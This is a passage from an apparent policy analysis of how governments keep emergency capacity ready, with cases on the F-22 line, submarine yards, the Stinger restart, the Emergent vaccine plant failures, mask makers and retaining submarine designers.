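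One of the hospitals meant for use after a nuclear attack sat in a county warehouse in Hood River, Oregon, from the 1960s. Columbia Gorge News reported that its crates had never been opened when a truck came to take it away.

Closing this stockpile looks defensible. Anderson judged that existing federal resources, if well coordinated, could handle most medical emergencies short of nuclear war or a major West Coast earthquake. Private owners held 88% of the country's drugs by value, and he worried more that the government no longer knew where those drugs were. Keeping a current list would have cost far less than running thousands of hospitals. But the government had lost its planning staff along with the stock, and Anderson concluded that it could no longer coordinate the medical response to a major crisis.

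This example considerably weakens the case for holding if that case depends only on restart costs. In 14 years, California had one emergency of the kind its stockpile was designed for, which suggests a p of about 7%. Adding the Cold War stockpile's roughly 18 years, in which the emergency it was designed for never came, lowers p to about 3%, almost exactly California's simple break-even. Pooling a flu stockpile with a nuclear one is crude, but it shows how much one forgotten case can change the answer.

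Disuse does not prove that holding was a mistake, however. If the yearly chance of need is 2.9%, a stockpile has a 56% chance of going unused for twenty years. For a catastrophe as large as nuclear war, even a tiny yearly chance of need could have justified the roughly $8 million a year that Congress provided, as long as the hospitals would have worked. The public record also omits some successes, such as the Californian tents that reappeared outside emergency departments in 2020.

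In *Porterville Alternate Care Site Provision of Oxygen at COVID-19 Pandemic Peak*, Montauk (2022), a doctor who worked at one of California's temporary care sites, argues that reviews of such programmes should record what went unused as well as what helped. Without such records, an official should estimate p from the history of the hazard, over a period chosen before looking at the results, and ignore how many famous cuts ended badly. If that estimate is close to break-even, better evidence on q and on the harm from delay will do more to settle whether to hold than another example of a discarded stockpile.

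## Keeping a weapons production line warm

A warm production line delivers weapons every year, unlike California's masks and ventilators, which sat in a warehouse until someone needed them. The government therefore pays for readiness through the price of weapons it may want anyway, which makes the holding cost harder to see. That cost is the extra amount the government pays for each weapon because the line runs slowly, plus the full price of any weapons that nobody wanted.

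### What sets the minimum sustaining rate

Pentagon budget documents give three production rates for many weapons: the maximum, the output of one eight-hour shift five days a week, and the minimum sustaining rate. The minimum sustaining rate is partly a judgement about money, although it looks like an engineering fact.

A factory pays for its buildings, managers, test equipment and security however little it makes. It can still build one missile a year, but this overhead can make that missile so expensive that the buyer gives up. Crew size is a stricter limit because some tasks need several certified people at once, and a worker who does a task only twice a year needs other work in between and perhaps retraining before each unit. Suppliers are often the tightest limit, because a firm that makes one specialised part has its own owners to satisfy and can stop making it.

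Suppose an assembly plant can keep its crew together by building 5 missiles a month, but its rocket-motor maker needs orders for 8 a month and its seeker maker needs orders for 15. The minimum sustaining rate for the whole missile is then 15 a month. The government could buy 15, or it could buy 8 and support the seeker maker separately, by ordering seekers ahead of need or giving the firm other work. The second option is worth pricing because it avoids buying 7 unwanted missiles a month.

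To estimate the rate, planners ask the main plant and its suppliers for prices at several yearly quantities, and how far yearly orders could fall before they would disperse the crew or leave the business. Planners can check the answers against past years of low output. But the firms that answer usually gain from a high figure, and a prime contractor may know little about its suppliers' own suppliers.

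The effect of a low production rate on unit cost is easier to measure. In *Ending F-22A Production* (2010), RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, multiplied the usual learning curve by a rate term, r^(ln c / ln 2), where r is the number of units ordered per year and c comes from past programmes. For airframes c was 0.89, so halving the yearly order raised the cost of each airframe by about 12%, and cutting the order from 20 to 5 raised it by 26%. For engines c was 0.97, so halving the order added only 3%.

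Fixed support costs mattered more. RAND assumed that spares, training equipment, laboratories, engine support and similar items would cost $622 million in every year of production, however many aircraft were built. That is $31 million per aircraft at 20 a year and $124 million at 5. On RAND's figures, an aircraft ordered in 2010 would have cost about $168 million at 20 a year and $311 million at 5, and support costs made up nearly two-thirds of the difference. The assumption is rough, since annual support spending had ranged from $392 million to $794 million over the previous five orders.

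### The F-22 study

By 2008 the US Congress had authorised 183 F-22 stealth fighters, a total later raised to 187, and had barred exports, so foreign orders could not keep the production line open. The Air Force asked RAND to compare four options: close the line permanently, close it for two years and then restart, keep it warm by building five aircraft a year for three years before speeding up again, or continue at 20 a year. Every option except permanent closure would deliver another 75 aircraft. The study could not assume many more because the contractors' forecasts of labour rates stopped at 2016.

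Younossi, Brancato and colleagues (2008), in *F-22A Post Multi-Year Procurement Options*, briefed the first results, and the 2010 monograph gave the full study.

| Option | Aircraft ordered each year from 2010 | Total, 2008 dollars | Average per aircraft, 2008 dollars | Total, then-year dollars (monograph) | Total, then-year dollars (briefing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | None | $0.4bn | – | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
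| Shutdown and restart | 0, 0, 5, 10, 20, 20, 20 | $17.0bn | $227m | $19.2bn | $19.0bn |
| Warm production | 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 20, 10 | $16.0bn | $213m | $17.8bn | $17.7bn |
| Continued production | 20, 20, 20, 15 | $13.0bn | $173m | $13.8bn | $13.7bn |

The briefing and the monograph differ by at most $0.2 billion in then-year dollars, the sums the government would actually pay each year, including inflation. The briefing's $19 billion is in then-year dollars, while the monograph's $17 billion is in 2008 dollars. Inflation adds most to the restart option because more of its spending comes late. Closing the line accounts for only $79 million of the $0.4 billion for permanent shutdown. Most of the rest is support for existing aircraft, which the Air Force would have to pay for anyway.

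According to the monograph's yearly tables, warm production costs $3 billion more than continuing at the full rate. About $1.9 billion of that is fixed support, because the same 75 aircraft take seven years to order instead of four, and about $0.9 billion is the higher cost of airframes, avionics and engines. Stopping and restarting costs $1 billion more than warm production. It saves two years of fixed support, worth $1.2 billion, but adds $1.8 billion to the cost of airframes, avionics and engines, largely because the workforce has to relearn the job. The more visible expenses of stopping and restarting, such as storing tools, rehiring workers and requalifying suppliers, total only $434 million.

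RAND based the relearning estimate on seven older programmes, none as complex as the F-22. Its earlier research on 11 programmes found no correlation between the length of a gap and production costs afterwards. If that is right, much of the loss comes from stopping production, however briefly, and keeping the gap short does little to reduce later unit costs. This is hard to reconcile with the steady monthly forgetting that Benkard found at Lockheed, but Lockheed never sent its whole crew home at once.

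The $1 billion advantage of warm production over a gap is sensitive to discounting. RAND did not discount future spending in these totals. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the advantage shrinks to about $0.6 billion.

A more serious problem is that the comparison holds only if the Air Force buys all 75 aircraft. If it kept the line warm for three years and then ended production, it would have paid about $4.7 billion for 15 aircraft that would have cost $2.6 billion at the full-rate average, a loss of about $2.1 billion. If it returned to full production instead, it would save about $1 billion. On those figures, keeping the line warm is worthwhile only if the chance of returning to full production is above roughly two-thirds. If the delay from restarting a closed line would do $1 billion of harm, the threshold falls to about one-half. The Defense Department decided to end production in April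 2009.

### What a gap does to suppliers

RAND also tried to find out how a two-year gap would affect suppliers. The airframe contractors were reluctant to let RAND question their suppliers, in case this made later negotiations harder, so the contractors' own supply managers answered instead. The survey covered 346 suppliers, who were 35% of the total but received over 90% of the money, according to Younossi and colleagues.

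The managers rated about 20% of suppliers as high risk, meaning they had at least a 50% chance of a problem that would compromise their availability. They expected only 2% of Lockheed's and Boeing's suppliers to leave the business. Their main worry was skilled labour, which they flagged for 75% of those suppliers, followed by the possible loss of production processes, at 51%. Avionics firms were the most exposed, with 44% at high risk. They made up 5% of suppliers but half the contract value.

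About 63% of the F-22's suppliers also worked on the F-35, a newer fighter. That work would keep them in business, but it could also occupy the workshops and people needed to build the F-22 again. A supplier returning to an existing process could take up to six months to requalify, and a new source for a complex system could take up to five years.

Suppliers start to wind down long before the last aircraft leaves the factory. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Options Presented* reported that Lockheed Martin said in mid-2008 it needed new orders by November to avoid disrupting its suppliers. The last aircraft was not due until 2011.

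### Keeping the tools but not the line

Congress then asked the Air Force for a plan to preserve the tooling. Graser, Brancato and colleagues (2011), in *Retaining F-22A Tooling*, put the extra cost at a modest $17 million. The Air Force stored the main tools at an army depot in California. Five years later, after Congress asked what a restart would take, it estimated start-up costs of $9.869 billion. TWZ (2018), a defence news site, obtained that estimate through a freedom of information request. The figures cover very different things:

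| Figure | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $17 million once, then about $0.15 million a year (2010 dollars) | Packing, moving and storing the tools needed only for new production | Workers, suppliers, factory space and the restart itself |
| $307 million (2010 dollars) | Planning a restart, setting up tools and facilities, and hiring | The aircraft, and the redesign of obsolete parts |
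| $9.869 billion (2016 dollars) | $5.768bn to redesign four subsystems, $1.218bn to requalify sources of parts and materials, $228m to refurbish tools, $1.156bn of other restart costs and $1.498bn of government costs | The 194 aircraft, at $206 million to $216 million each |

The $17 million preserved most of the tooling, with about 95% still available in 2016. But refurbishing the tools made up only 2% of the estimated start-up cost, while redesign made up 58%. The radar and the engine were both out of production, and one of the four "subsystems" was a placeholder for obsolete equipment that the Air Force had not yet identified. The factory space was gone or in use for other programmes. As in GAO's example of a production break, saving the tools cost little but did not prevent most of the loss. In a study of the C-17 transport aircraft, RAND cautioned that keeping tools may not be worthwhile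 if a restart is unlikely.

TWZ thought the start-up figure was peculiarly high and pointed out that the Air Force had repeatedly worried that new F-22s would compete with the F-35 for money. Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson gave a looser estimate of $7 billion to $10 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22*. An agency that does not want to reopen a line has a reason to favour a high estimate of the restart cost, just as a contractor has a reason to favour a high estimate of the minimum sustaining rate.

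### The submarine gap

American shipyards started no new submarines after 1991. The Cold War had ended, the Navy had more attack submarines than it needed, and pausing production seemed like an easy way to save money. In January 1993 the Defense Department asked RAND whether to let production stop and restart it later or to continue at a low rate.

*The U.S. Submarine Production Base* (Birkler, Schank and colleagues, 1994) examined how long a production gap could last and still leave the Navy with enough submarines. Submarines then retired after about 30 years, and existing ones would soon leave the fleet at about four a year. To keep a fleet of 40 or more, the Navy had to start building the next class by about 2001.

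Restart time depended heavily on how many skilled workers the yard kept. According to the study's summary, which the Naval Submarine League published, a yard left with 250 skilled workers would take over ten years to deliver its first submarine, and a yard with 1,000 would take six. Building aircraft carriers or overhauling submarines could keep those workers together in the meantime. Most of the roughly 1,000 suppliers of non-nuclear parts could resume quickly, but between a few and a few dozen products depended on skills that might be hard to recover, and recovering them could cost up to $500 million.

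RAND then added up the discounted cost of building and running the fleet until 2030. For a fleet of 40, the longest gap saved about $700 million if submarines served for 30 years and about $200 million if they served for 35. In every case RAND examined, the difference was under $1 billion, within the study's margin of error. Extending the submarines' service life by five years would save far more, about $2 billion, though the Navy had yet to establish that this was feasible.

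The study recommended starting a third submarine of the expensive Seawolf class in 1996 and a new class around 1998. Its figures did not show that continuous production was cheaper. The recommendation rested on the view that an uncertain saving from pausing production did not justify risks that nobody could price, such as losing nuclear licences, losing designers, or having an accident on a boat built by an inexperienced crew. The estimate also made no allowance for solving unexpected problems after a restart, so it probably understated the cost of a pause.

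The Navy largely followed this advice. The third Seawolf, the USS Jimmy Carter, entered service in 2005, and work on the first Virginia-class submarine began in the late 1990s. The two surviving shipyards shared construction of each Virginia. The Navy ordered roughly one a year until 2011, when it began ordering two. As of 2026, the yards have never sustained deliveries at that rate. Output has been about 1.1 to 1.2 boats a year since 2022.

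The main fear in 1993 was losing the ability to build nuclear submarines, and low-rate work preserved it. The yards completed a new design and have been delivering it for two decades. But low-rate work did not preserve the ability to double output on request. A yard that builds one boat a year trains only enough apprentices for that rate, and its suppliers don't keep spare machines for orders they don't expect. The low rate of the 1990s is only part of the cause, since the yards have also lost experienced workers since the pandemic and taken on a new class of much larger missile submarines. But RAND had already calculated that one boat a year could not sustain a fleet of even 30, and that a fleet of 40 needed two a year. For more than a decade, the Navy ordered enough boats to keep the industry alive but too few for the fleet it wanted.

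### Restarting the Stinger

The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, had a much longer gap between US purchases. The United States sent Ukraine more than 1,400 of them within months of Russia's invasion in February 2022, but the Pentagon had not bought any for about 18 years. The manufacturer, Raytheon, was still making a small number for a foreign customer, so the production line was not completely cold.

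That small order kept a factory open but did not maintain the missile's supply chain. In April 2022 Greg Hayes, then the company's chief executive, told investors that it had very limited stocks of material for Stingers and that some components were no longer sold, so engineers would have to redesign electronics in the seeker head, the part that finds the target.

The Army ordered 1,300 missiles in May 2022. A year later Wes Kremer, who ran Raytheon's weapons business, said the order would take about 30 months to deliver, mostly because the company had to set up the factory and train people. It had called back retired employees, some in their seventies, to teach the new staff, and it had pulled old test equipment out of storage. It also kept much of the old hand assembly. A version designed for automated production would have been easier to build, but the company would have had to qualify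 the weapon again.

The Army planned to raise output from about 40 missiles a month to 60 by 2025. Replacing the 1,400 missiles the United States gave away in the first months of the war would take nearly three years at 40 a month and nearly two at 60. Even if the line had reached the higher rate at the end of 2024, it would have needed until late 2026 to replace them, with none left for other customers.

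Keeping the whole line running at a healthy rate for 18 years would have produced thousands of missiles the Army did not want. Buying the obsolete components before they became unavailable, or redesigning the seeker between crises, would have cost much less and removed one of the main causes of delay.

### The tank plant in Lima

Warm lines also provide jobs and profits, and critics say this is often why they survive. The usual example is the government-owned plant in Lima, Ohio, where General Dynamics upgrades Abrams tanks. In 2012 the Army wanted to stop this work from 2014 to 2017 and resume with a more advanced version. It already had thousands of tanks, many recently modernised, and expected to save up to $3 billion. General Ray Odierno, then the Army's chief of staff, told Congress that it did not need more tanks.

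General Dynamics argued that closing and reopening the plant would be expensive and would scatter its workers and suppliers. In a letter, 173 House members urged the Pentagon to keep the line open. Congress provided the money over the Army's objections, and by 2013 supporters were seeking an extra $436 million for tanks.

The Army returned to large-scale upgrades after Russia seized Crimea, and Poland ordered 250 new-model Abrams in 2022. The plant's defenders can cite this demand, but it does not show that three more years of work were necessary, because the Army had always intended to resume in 2017. When the United States promised Ukraine 31 tanks in 2023, it first planned to send the latest model, then switched to older tanks in stock because refurbishing them was quicker, though this still required workers who could do it.

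The Lima case therefore does not clearly show that readiness was bought at a fair price, nor does it prove that the line was useless. The Army had its own interest in the dispute, because it wanted the money for other things, but the weak evidence for keeping the line open was more telling. Its defenders needed to name the skills and suppliers that would disappear in three years, estimate the lowest cost of keeping each, and show that foreign orders would not sustain them. A total number of jobs at risk does not establish any of this. The F-22 survey was similarly weak, because it relied on firms that would profit from continued production to judge the danger of stopping it, and RAND warned readers to treat the results with caution.

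### Choosing a rate

A planner who expects to need the full rate again within a year or two should first work out the cost of continuing at that rate, since the F-22 figures show how quickly fixed costs erode the savings from slowing down. Slow production makes more sense if the government can use the output, as the Navy could use a third Seawolf. If it can't, it will usually do better to pay to keep only the scarce parts of the line, such as a core crew or one fragile supplier, than to buy weapons it doesn't want. It can keep the crew by giving them other work, and it can buy a final stock of components from a supplier that is about to leave. If the government is unlikely to need the line again, it should close it and keep the tools only if storage is cheap.

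The comparison should also include extending the life of existing weapons. This produced the largest saving in the submarine study, but neither of the options the Pentagon had asked about included it.

If the government does choose a low rate, several signs suggest that it is too low:

- A supplier sets a date for final orders, or asks for a minimum order larger than the government's yearly need.
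- The cost per unit, leaving out fixed support, rises well beyond what past cuts in the rate would predict. On RAND's airframe figures, halving the order should add about 12%.
- Only one or two people can still perform a critical task, and they do it too rarely to train anyone else.
- Engineers find that a part is out of production only when they try to order it.
- The government pays for a modest increase in output and deliveries do not rise.

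## Paying vaccine and mask makers to stay ready

Private firms make most vaccines and masks, and they cannot afford to keep a factory free in case a government needs it. A government that wants a factory kept free has to pay the firm to do so.

A government can pay a firm a reservation fee to keep space, equipment and staff available and to turn away other customers, but the plant may then stand idle in quiet years. It can instead guarantee a minimum order of actual products or services, which gives the firm's staff some practice, though how much depends on the size of the minimum. It can also pay to build or refit a plant, let the firm use it commercially, and take over the capacity in an emergency. This covers the building and equipment but not the staff, and the firm has to find customers who will accept losing their place at short notice.

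### Three plants for the next pandemic

The United States tried all of these in one programme, the Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) traces it to the 2009 flu pandemic, when vaccine arrived too late for most people. In 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) signed contracts for three sites. HHS wanted at least 50 million finished doses of flu vaccine within four months of a pandemic's start. In quiet years the sites would train workers and help other companies develop drugs and vaccines. BARDA, the HHS office that funds such products, ran the programme.

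| Site | Public money for the plant | Site's own share | Production orders before Covid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent, Baltimore | $136.7m | $62.0m | $32.1m, for small batches of Ebola, Zika and other products, and for testing a vaccine additive |
| Texas A&M, College Station | $176.7m | $112.0m | $1.1m, to transfer the process for an anthrax vaccine |
| CSL Seqirus, Holly Springs | $89.6m | $30.9m | None; it left the programme in 2018 |

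The contracts required HHS to order an agreed minimum, but the sites still did not get regular work. Two sites had orders at the same time for only 18 months. In 2018 a joint team from BARDA and the Defense Department found that two of the sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%.

BARDA spent about $4 million a year on orders before the pandemic. Officials from BARDA and one site told GAO that keeping a single facility ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. For three facilities that would be $90 million to $180 million, so the orders covered 2% to 4% of that amount. BARDA sought money to sustain the sites, but HHS left the money out of its budgets for fiscal years 2018 to 2020. BARDA also avoided formally declaring sites ready to help other developers, because doing so would have obliged it to pay fees it could not afford.

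Commercial customers did not fill the gap. They worried that the government would evict them in an emergency. The sites also had no record of making approved products, which deterred the customers whose work would have helped build one.

### Paid for but not exercised

BARDA distinguished capacity (buildings and equipment) from capability (the skills, materials and quality controls needed to produce reliably at scale). The programme had paid for capacity but had hardly exercised capability. Making small batches for clinical trials provided limited practice, because a commercial plant has to repeat a process many times at high volume while maintaining quality.

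An unexercised plant is less likely to work when needed, which lowers q in the break-even rule and makes the holding cost harder to justify. Inspectors also learn less from an idle plant. BARDA officials said it was difficult to assess a site's capability when the site was not making anything.

### The contamination in Baltimore

In May 2020 HHS gave Emergent's Baltimore plant, known as Bayview, its first large order. It was worth $628 million, later raised to about $651 million, and $542 million of that was to reserve capacity at Bayview and two smaller Emergent plants. Keeping one plant ready for eight quiet years, at $30 million to $60 million a year, would have cost $240 million to $480 million.

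HHS owed the fee of more than $27 million a month even if the plants made nothing, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), a memo by the House majority's staff. Emergent's finance chief told investors that the reservation involved minimal costs. In a New York Times article reprinted by NZ Herald, Emergent and HHS defended the fee as compensation for other work the company gave up. That is plausible for 2020, when vaccine developers were competing for factory space, but it would not have justified such a fee in 2018, when the plants had few customers to lose.

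In April 2020 inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that Bayview was not properly training employees for their tasks or adequately separating areas to prevent contamination. In June an adviser to Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme, reported that Bayview had focused on research and development for more than eight years and that its staffing plans looked inadequate. HHS nevertheless concluded that Emergent had the experience to manufacture at commercial scale.

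Bayview then had to make two vaccines at once, one for Johnson & Johnson and one for AstraZeneca. Both used live viruses as carriers, so a trace of one could spoil a batch of the other. In its formal reply to FDA, Emergent (2021) said that the urgency of the pandemic had led to a decision to make both at full scale immediately. It also acknowledged that the plant was operating at full capacity for the first time.

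*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes what followed. Emergent told HHS in the summer of 2020 that most of its temporary employees had little or no pharmaceutical experience. Microbes ruined seven AstraZeneca batches in October and November, and AstraZeneca's specialists traced the problem partly to poor cleaning. In December, contamination and equipment failure led to the loss of about 30 million Johnson & Johnson doses. In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson found that a batch made in January and February contained the virus from AstraZeneca's vaccine.

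FDA inspectors returned on 12 April, and Michigan Public (2021) reported that four days later the agency asked Emergent to stop making new material. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published the inspectors' observations, which describe ordinary lapses. Security footage showed workers dragging unsealed bags of waste from one vaccine's production area through a warehouse corridor, where the bags touched containers of manufacturing materials. One worker entered both vaccines' production areas on 19 days in about a month and recorded a shower only once. The observations were not a final ruling, and Emergent said its tests found viral contamination in only the one batch.

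Production resumed in August 2021, but the losses continued. By the committees' count, they eventually reached 525 million doses:

| Doses | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| About 240 million | Stopped or rejected in late 2020 and early 2021 |
| About 60 million | Expired in quarantine |
| About 90 million | Stopped or rejected after production resumed |
| About 135 million | Also made after production resumed, and rejected by August 2022 |

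The last figure comes from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions Rendered 135* (2022). KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds* reports that Emergent said the committees' earlier estimate of nearly 400 million was inaccurate. FDA did release about 180 million doses the plant made before the pause, about three-eighths of its output up to then on the committees' figures.

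HHS ended the contract in November 2021. The committees put HHS's payments at $330 million, while GAO lists $506 million for the same order. HHS did not try to recover what it had paid before the contamination, partly because some of the doses were usable.

Bad management seems to have contributed to these failures, along with eight years of underuse. BARDA and FDA had both found serious problems before HHS placed the order, and an Emergent executive wrote that he had warned his superiors about quality "for a few years". Before an FDA visit in February 2021, employees removed tags marking two containers as having a possible quality problem, and a consultant to the company believed they did so to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention. BARDA officials largely blamed underuse when they spoke to GAO, but they had an interest in that explanation because it makes the failure a matter of missing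 money. More practice would not necessarily have cured the bad management, but it would probably have exposed it earlier, when a ruined batch would have wasted money but not scarce vaccine.

Texas A&M offers some support for the underuse explanation, because BARDA's audits found inconsistent record keeping and other quality problems at the university's main subcontractor too. No site in the programme reliably produced vaccine for the national population.

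### A reserve that works every year

Seasonal flu vaccine production gives governments a reserve that is used every year. Manufacturers make well over 100 million doses a year for the American market and change the strains as the virus evolves. In a flu pandemic, they can make vaccine for the new strain using the same process, crews, suppliers and inspectors. Patients and insurers pay most of the cost of keeping this capacity ready, because they want the vaccine even when there is no pandemic.

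The 2009 H1N1 pandemic tested this reserve. Scientists identified the new virus in April, and in September FDA approved vaccines from four manufacturers as strain changes to products it had already licensed. Americans began receiving them in early October. But the virus grew poorly in the chicken eggs that most manufacturers used, and October deliveries fell well short of official forecasts. Infections peaked late that month, before most people could get a dose. Supply then overtook demand, and by mid-2010 about 40 million doses had expired.

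HHS concluded in its own review that the country had made and tested the vaccine effectively but too slowly. Annual production had kept the manufacturers competent, but it had not sped up the growth of the virus in eggs. The 2012 programme was meant to fix the delay, and an HHS page links it to a call by presidential advisers for more flexible vaccine plants. HHS paid for potentially faster plants but then gave them too little work to become reliable.

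The Holly Springs site suggests a better combination of public funding and commercial sales. In fiscal 2009, before the 2012 programme began, BARDA awarded about $487 million to build a flu vaccine plant there, under a deal in which it was to pay about 40% of the cost and the company about 60%. The plant grows flu virus in animal cells instead of eggs. CSL Seqirus received no production orders under the 2012 programme, but it could sell seasonal vaccine from the plant, and in 2024 the government hired it to prepare about 4.8 million doses of bird flu vaccine.

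But a flu plant is mainly a reserve against flu. The Holly Springs site took no part in the programme's Covid response. A government that wants protection against an unknown disease needs some plants with adaptable equipment, and these are the least likely to have a steady product of their own.

### The mask makers that expanded

Masks are much easier to make than vaccines, so a lack of skill was less of a problem than a lack of demand. Prestige Ameritech, a Texas manufacturer, expanded during the 2009 pandemic and lost the extra orders when it ended. In January 2020 its co-owner told HHS that the company still had four idle lines for N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter fine particles. The lines could make about 7 million a month, but he warned that restarting them would be difficult and expensive. HHS did not take up the offer at the time.

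Dozens of firms entered the business or expanded during the next year. Their market shrank in 2021 as vaccination spread, mask rules ended and cheap imports returned. Many laid off workers, stopped making masks or closed. The number of closures is uncertain, as is domestic output in 2025 and 2026. The number of machines still installed would be a poor guide to output, because a production line without orders soon loses its operators.

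The federal government responded mainly with purchasing rules. The infrastructure law of November 2021 required three departments, including HHS and Veterans Affairs, to buy American-made protective equipment under contracts of at least two years, with exceptions for shortages and unreasonable prices. But hospitals buy far more masks than those departments. From 2023 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, offered hospitals extra payments to cover the added cost of American-made surgical N95s. The government also raised its tariff on Chinese masks to 25% in 2024 and scheduled an increase to 50% for January 2026.

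None of these measures guarantees a factory a certain number of orders. Imported masks may still be cheaper after a tariff. If an imported mask costs 3 cents and an American one 8 cents, a 50% tariff raises the imported price to 4.5 cents, and a hospital that looks only at price will still import. A contract for a fixed yearly quantity would do more to keep a production line running, and the government could use part of the output to renew its stockpile.

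### Testing readiness before paying for it

The Emergent order already required the company to stay ready. It called for monthly reports and quarterly presentations and gave HHS the right to visit the site (HHS, 2020). But the fee came due as time passed, and HHS had to give written notice before visiting. HHS began withholding $18.5 million of the $27 million monthly fee only after it learned of the contamination.

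A better contract would start by having the plant regularly make something people use, at or above its minimum sustaining rate. The product should be similar enough to the emergency one to keep the same crew and controls in use. If no commercial product fits, the government has to place the orders itself and secure the money for them before it builds the plant.

Inspections should include unannounced visits while the plant is running. Customers should be able to send in their own quality staff. Emergent turned away Johnson & Johnson's quality staff in the week before FDA's February 2021 visit. A serious finding should block a larger order until inspectors confirm the problem is fixed. At Bayview, HHS placed its order about a month after the FDA inspection that found the problems.

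Drills have to be at the scale the emergency plan assumes. If the plan calls for a plant to make two vaccines side by side, the drill should do the same, because a test with one product cannot reveal cross-contamination. An independent laboratory should then decide whether the batch would have been fit for release. Such a drill is expensive, but the government can recover some of the cost if the batch is a vaccine it can use or sell.

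Part of the payment should depend on whether test batches succeed. If a plant costs $45 million a year to keep ready, the government might pay $30 million in monthly instalments and the other $15 million once a full-scale batch passes. If the batch fails, the government should withhold the firm's profit but keep paying the crew who have to fix the problem, because they would leave if all payments stopped. BARDA would also need enough staff to enforce these terms. In April 2022, while planning a successor programme, it had half the contracting staff it needed for its existing contracts, according to GAO.

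## Keeping specialist staff when demand for their work stops

A government can't store a team the way it can store factory tools. The Air Force found most of its F-22 tools years after production ended, but specialists without real work may leave even on full pay, because their skills are fading and another employer can offer them better career prospects.

The most capable staff usually have the most outside offers, so they are likely to leave first. A team that shrinks by a fifth may therefore lose much more than a fifth of its ability. The loss also makes recovery harder, because a team with too few experienced people can't train replacements quickly.

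### How small a team can get

An appendix to RAND's *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007) shows how team size affects recovery, using a hypothetical team that will need 100 people at the peak of its next project. New recruits start half as productive as veterans and take eight years to catch up. Each year, 3% of staff leave for reasons other than retirement, and the team can hire at most one person for every four it already has.

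| Staff kept during the gap, as a share of the later peak | Extra cost of the project | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4% | None |
| 50% | 9% | None |
| 25% | 15% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% |

The model moves in steps of a year, so it can miss short delays. But the delay grows quickly when the team starts at less than half of the peak, because the model limits each year's growth to a percentage of the team's current size. A team growing by 25% a year needs about three years to double and about ten to grow tenfold. When RAND let the team grow by more than 50% a year, its starting size had little effect on the schedule.

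A manager can use the same arithmetic to set a rough minimum team size. If a team can grow by a share g each year and must reach N people within T years, it needs at least N / (1 + g)^T people now. A team that must reach 40 people in two years and can grow by half each year needs 18. If it can grow by only a quarter each year, it needs 26. These figures ignore departures, so the true minimum is higher. The team also needs at least one person, and preferably two, for every skill that nobody else has.

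The growth limit depends partly on how many newcomers a veteran can train. In another of RAND's examples, each veteran can train three, so a team with two veterans and 15 newcomers can train only six at a time. The other nine draw salaries while they wait.

### The submarine designers

Until the 2000s, the US Navy had always started designing a new nuclear submarine before it finished designing the previous one. But as the design of the Virginia class was ending, the Navy's plans implied that the next design would not start until about 2014. The Navy asked RAND what to do with the designers and engineers at its two submarine yards, Electric Boat and Northrop Grumman Newport News.

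Britain had recently faced a similar gap between its Vanguard and Astute submarine classes. It gave too little attention to its designers, and the defence ministry let its own experts disperse. By 2005 the Astute programme was three years late and almost $2 billion over budget.

RAND's model compared two policies. A shipyard could let its staff fall to match the remaining work, which would save on salaries but mean paying later for recruitment, training and slow work by beginners. Or it could keep a minimum number of staff and pay those it didn't need until the next design began. RAND assumed that this design would take 15 years and 35 million hours of work, much like the Virginia class, and that each 1% of delay would add 1% to the cost. It then varied the minimum to find which number of staff cost the least overall.

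| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest number of staff to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of surplus staff during the gap | $0.6bn | $0.9bn |
| That cost plus the new design | $3.5bn | $3.7bn |
| New design if the yard keeps no surplus staff | $3.9bn | $5.8bn |
| Delay if the yard keeps no surplus staff | About 3 years | About 7 years |

Other work would always occupy about 400 of the 800 at Electric Boat, so only the rest could be surplus. Newport News had more to lose because its designers' work on a new aircraft carrier would end in about 2015.

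These totals apply only if the next submarine is built. At Electric Boat, spending $0.6 billion during the gap cuts the later design cost by $1 billion, from $3.9 billion to $2.9 billion. Keeping the staff therefore saves money on average only if the chance that the Navy goes ahead with the submarine is above about 60%. At Newport News the threshold is about 30%. Both thresholds would be lower if they included the harm from a late submarine.

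The result for Electric Boat was fairly stable. The cheapest number of staff to keep stayed between 750 and 850 for any start date from 2009 to 2018, although each extra year of waiting cost about $100 million. Worse assumptions about resignations, hiring and productivity raised the number to 1,000, and better ones lowered it to 650. Keeping surplus staff remained cheaper than keeping none up to a total of about 1,400, so the yard had a wide margin for error.

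The inputs are more open to doubt. The yards that supplied the figures on hiring, training and productivity stood to receive the money for surplus staff, so they had an incentive to overstate the cost of rebuilding, though RAND did compare their figures with those from other shipyards. The model could also underestimate that cost. It removed staff evenly across ages and levels of experience, when the best designers might leave first, and it did not allow for people avoiding an industry that looked unstable.

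Which 800 people stay also matters. Electric Boat listed 639 technical competencies for designing a submarine, and nearly 40% took at least five years of experience to develop. Two, both in modelling water flow, required a doctorate and at least ten years of experience. But roughly 65% of the yard's engineering support staff were over 50, and union rules could make it hard to keep younger people. A yard could therefore keep the right number of staff and still lose many of them to retirement before the new design began.

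### Finding them something to do

Paying people to stay does not keep them in practice, so RAND looked for work that would. The yards could keep improving the Virginia class, but such upgrades rarely change the basic shape of the hull or the layout of the machinery. They could also design submarines that the Navy might never build, as Germany does about every six years. Such a design study occupies only 25 to 50 people, who never find out whether a shipyard could build their design or how it would perform at sea. Neither option gives designers proper practice in making all of a submarine's systems work together.

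Work on surface ships offered limited help, because the current designs would be finished before work on the new submarine began. Staff could also work for allies, and Electric Boat had already lent some to help finish the Astute drawings. But this required the two countries' schedules to fit together and both countries to be willing to share secrets.

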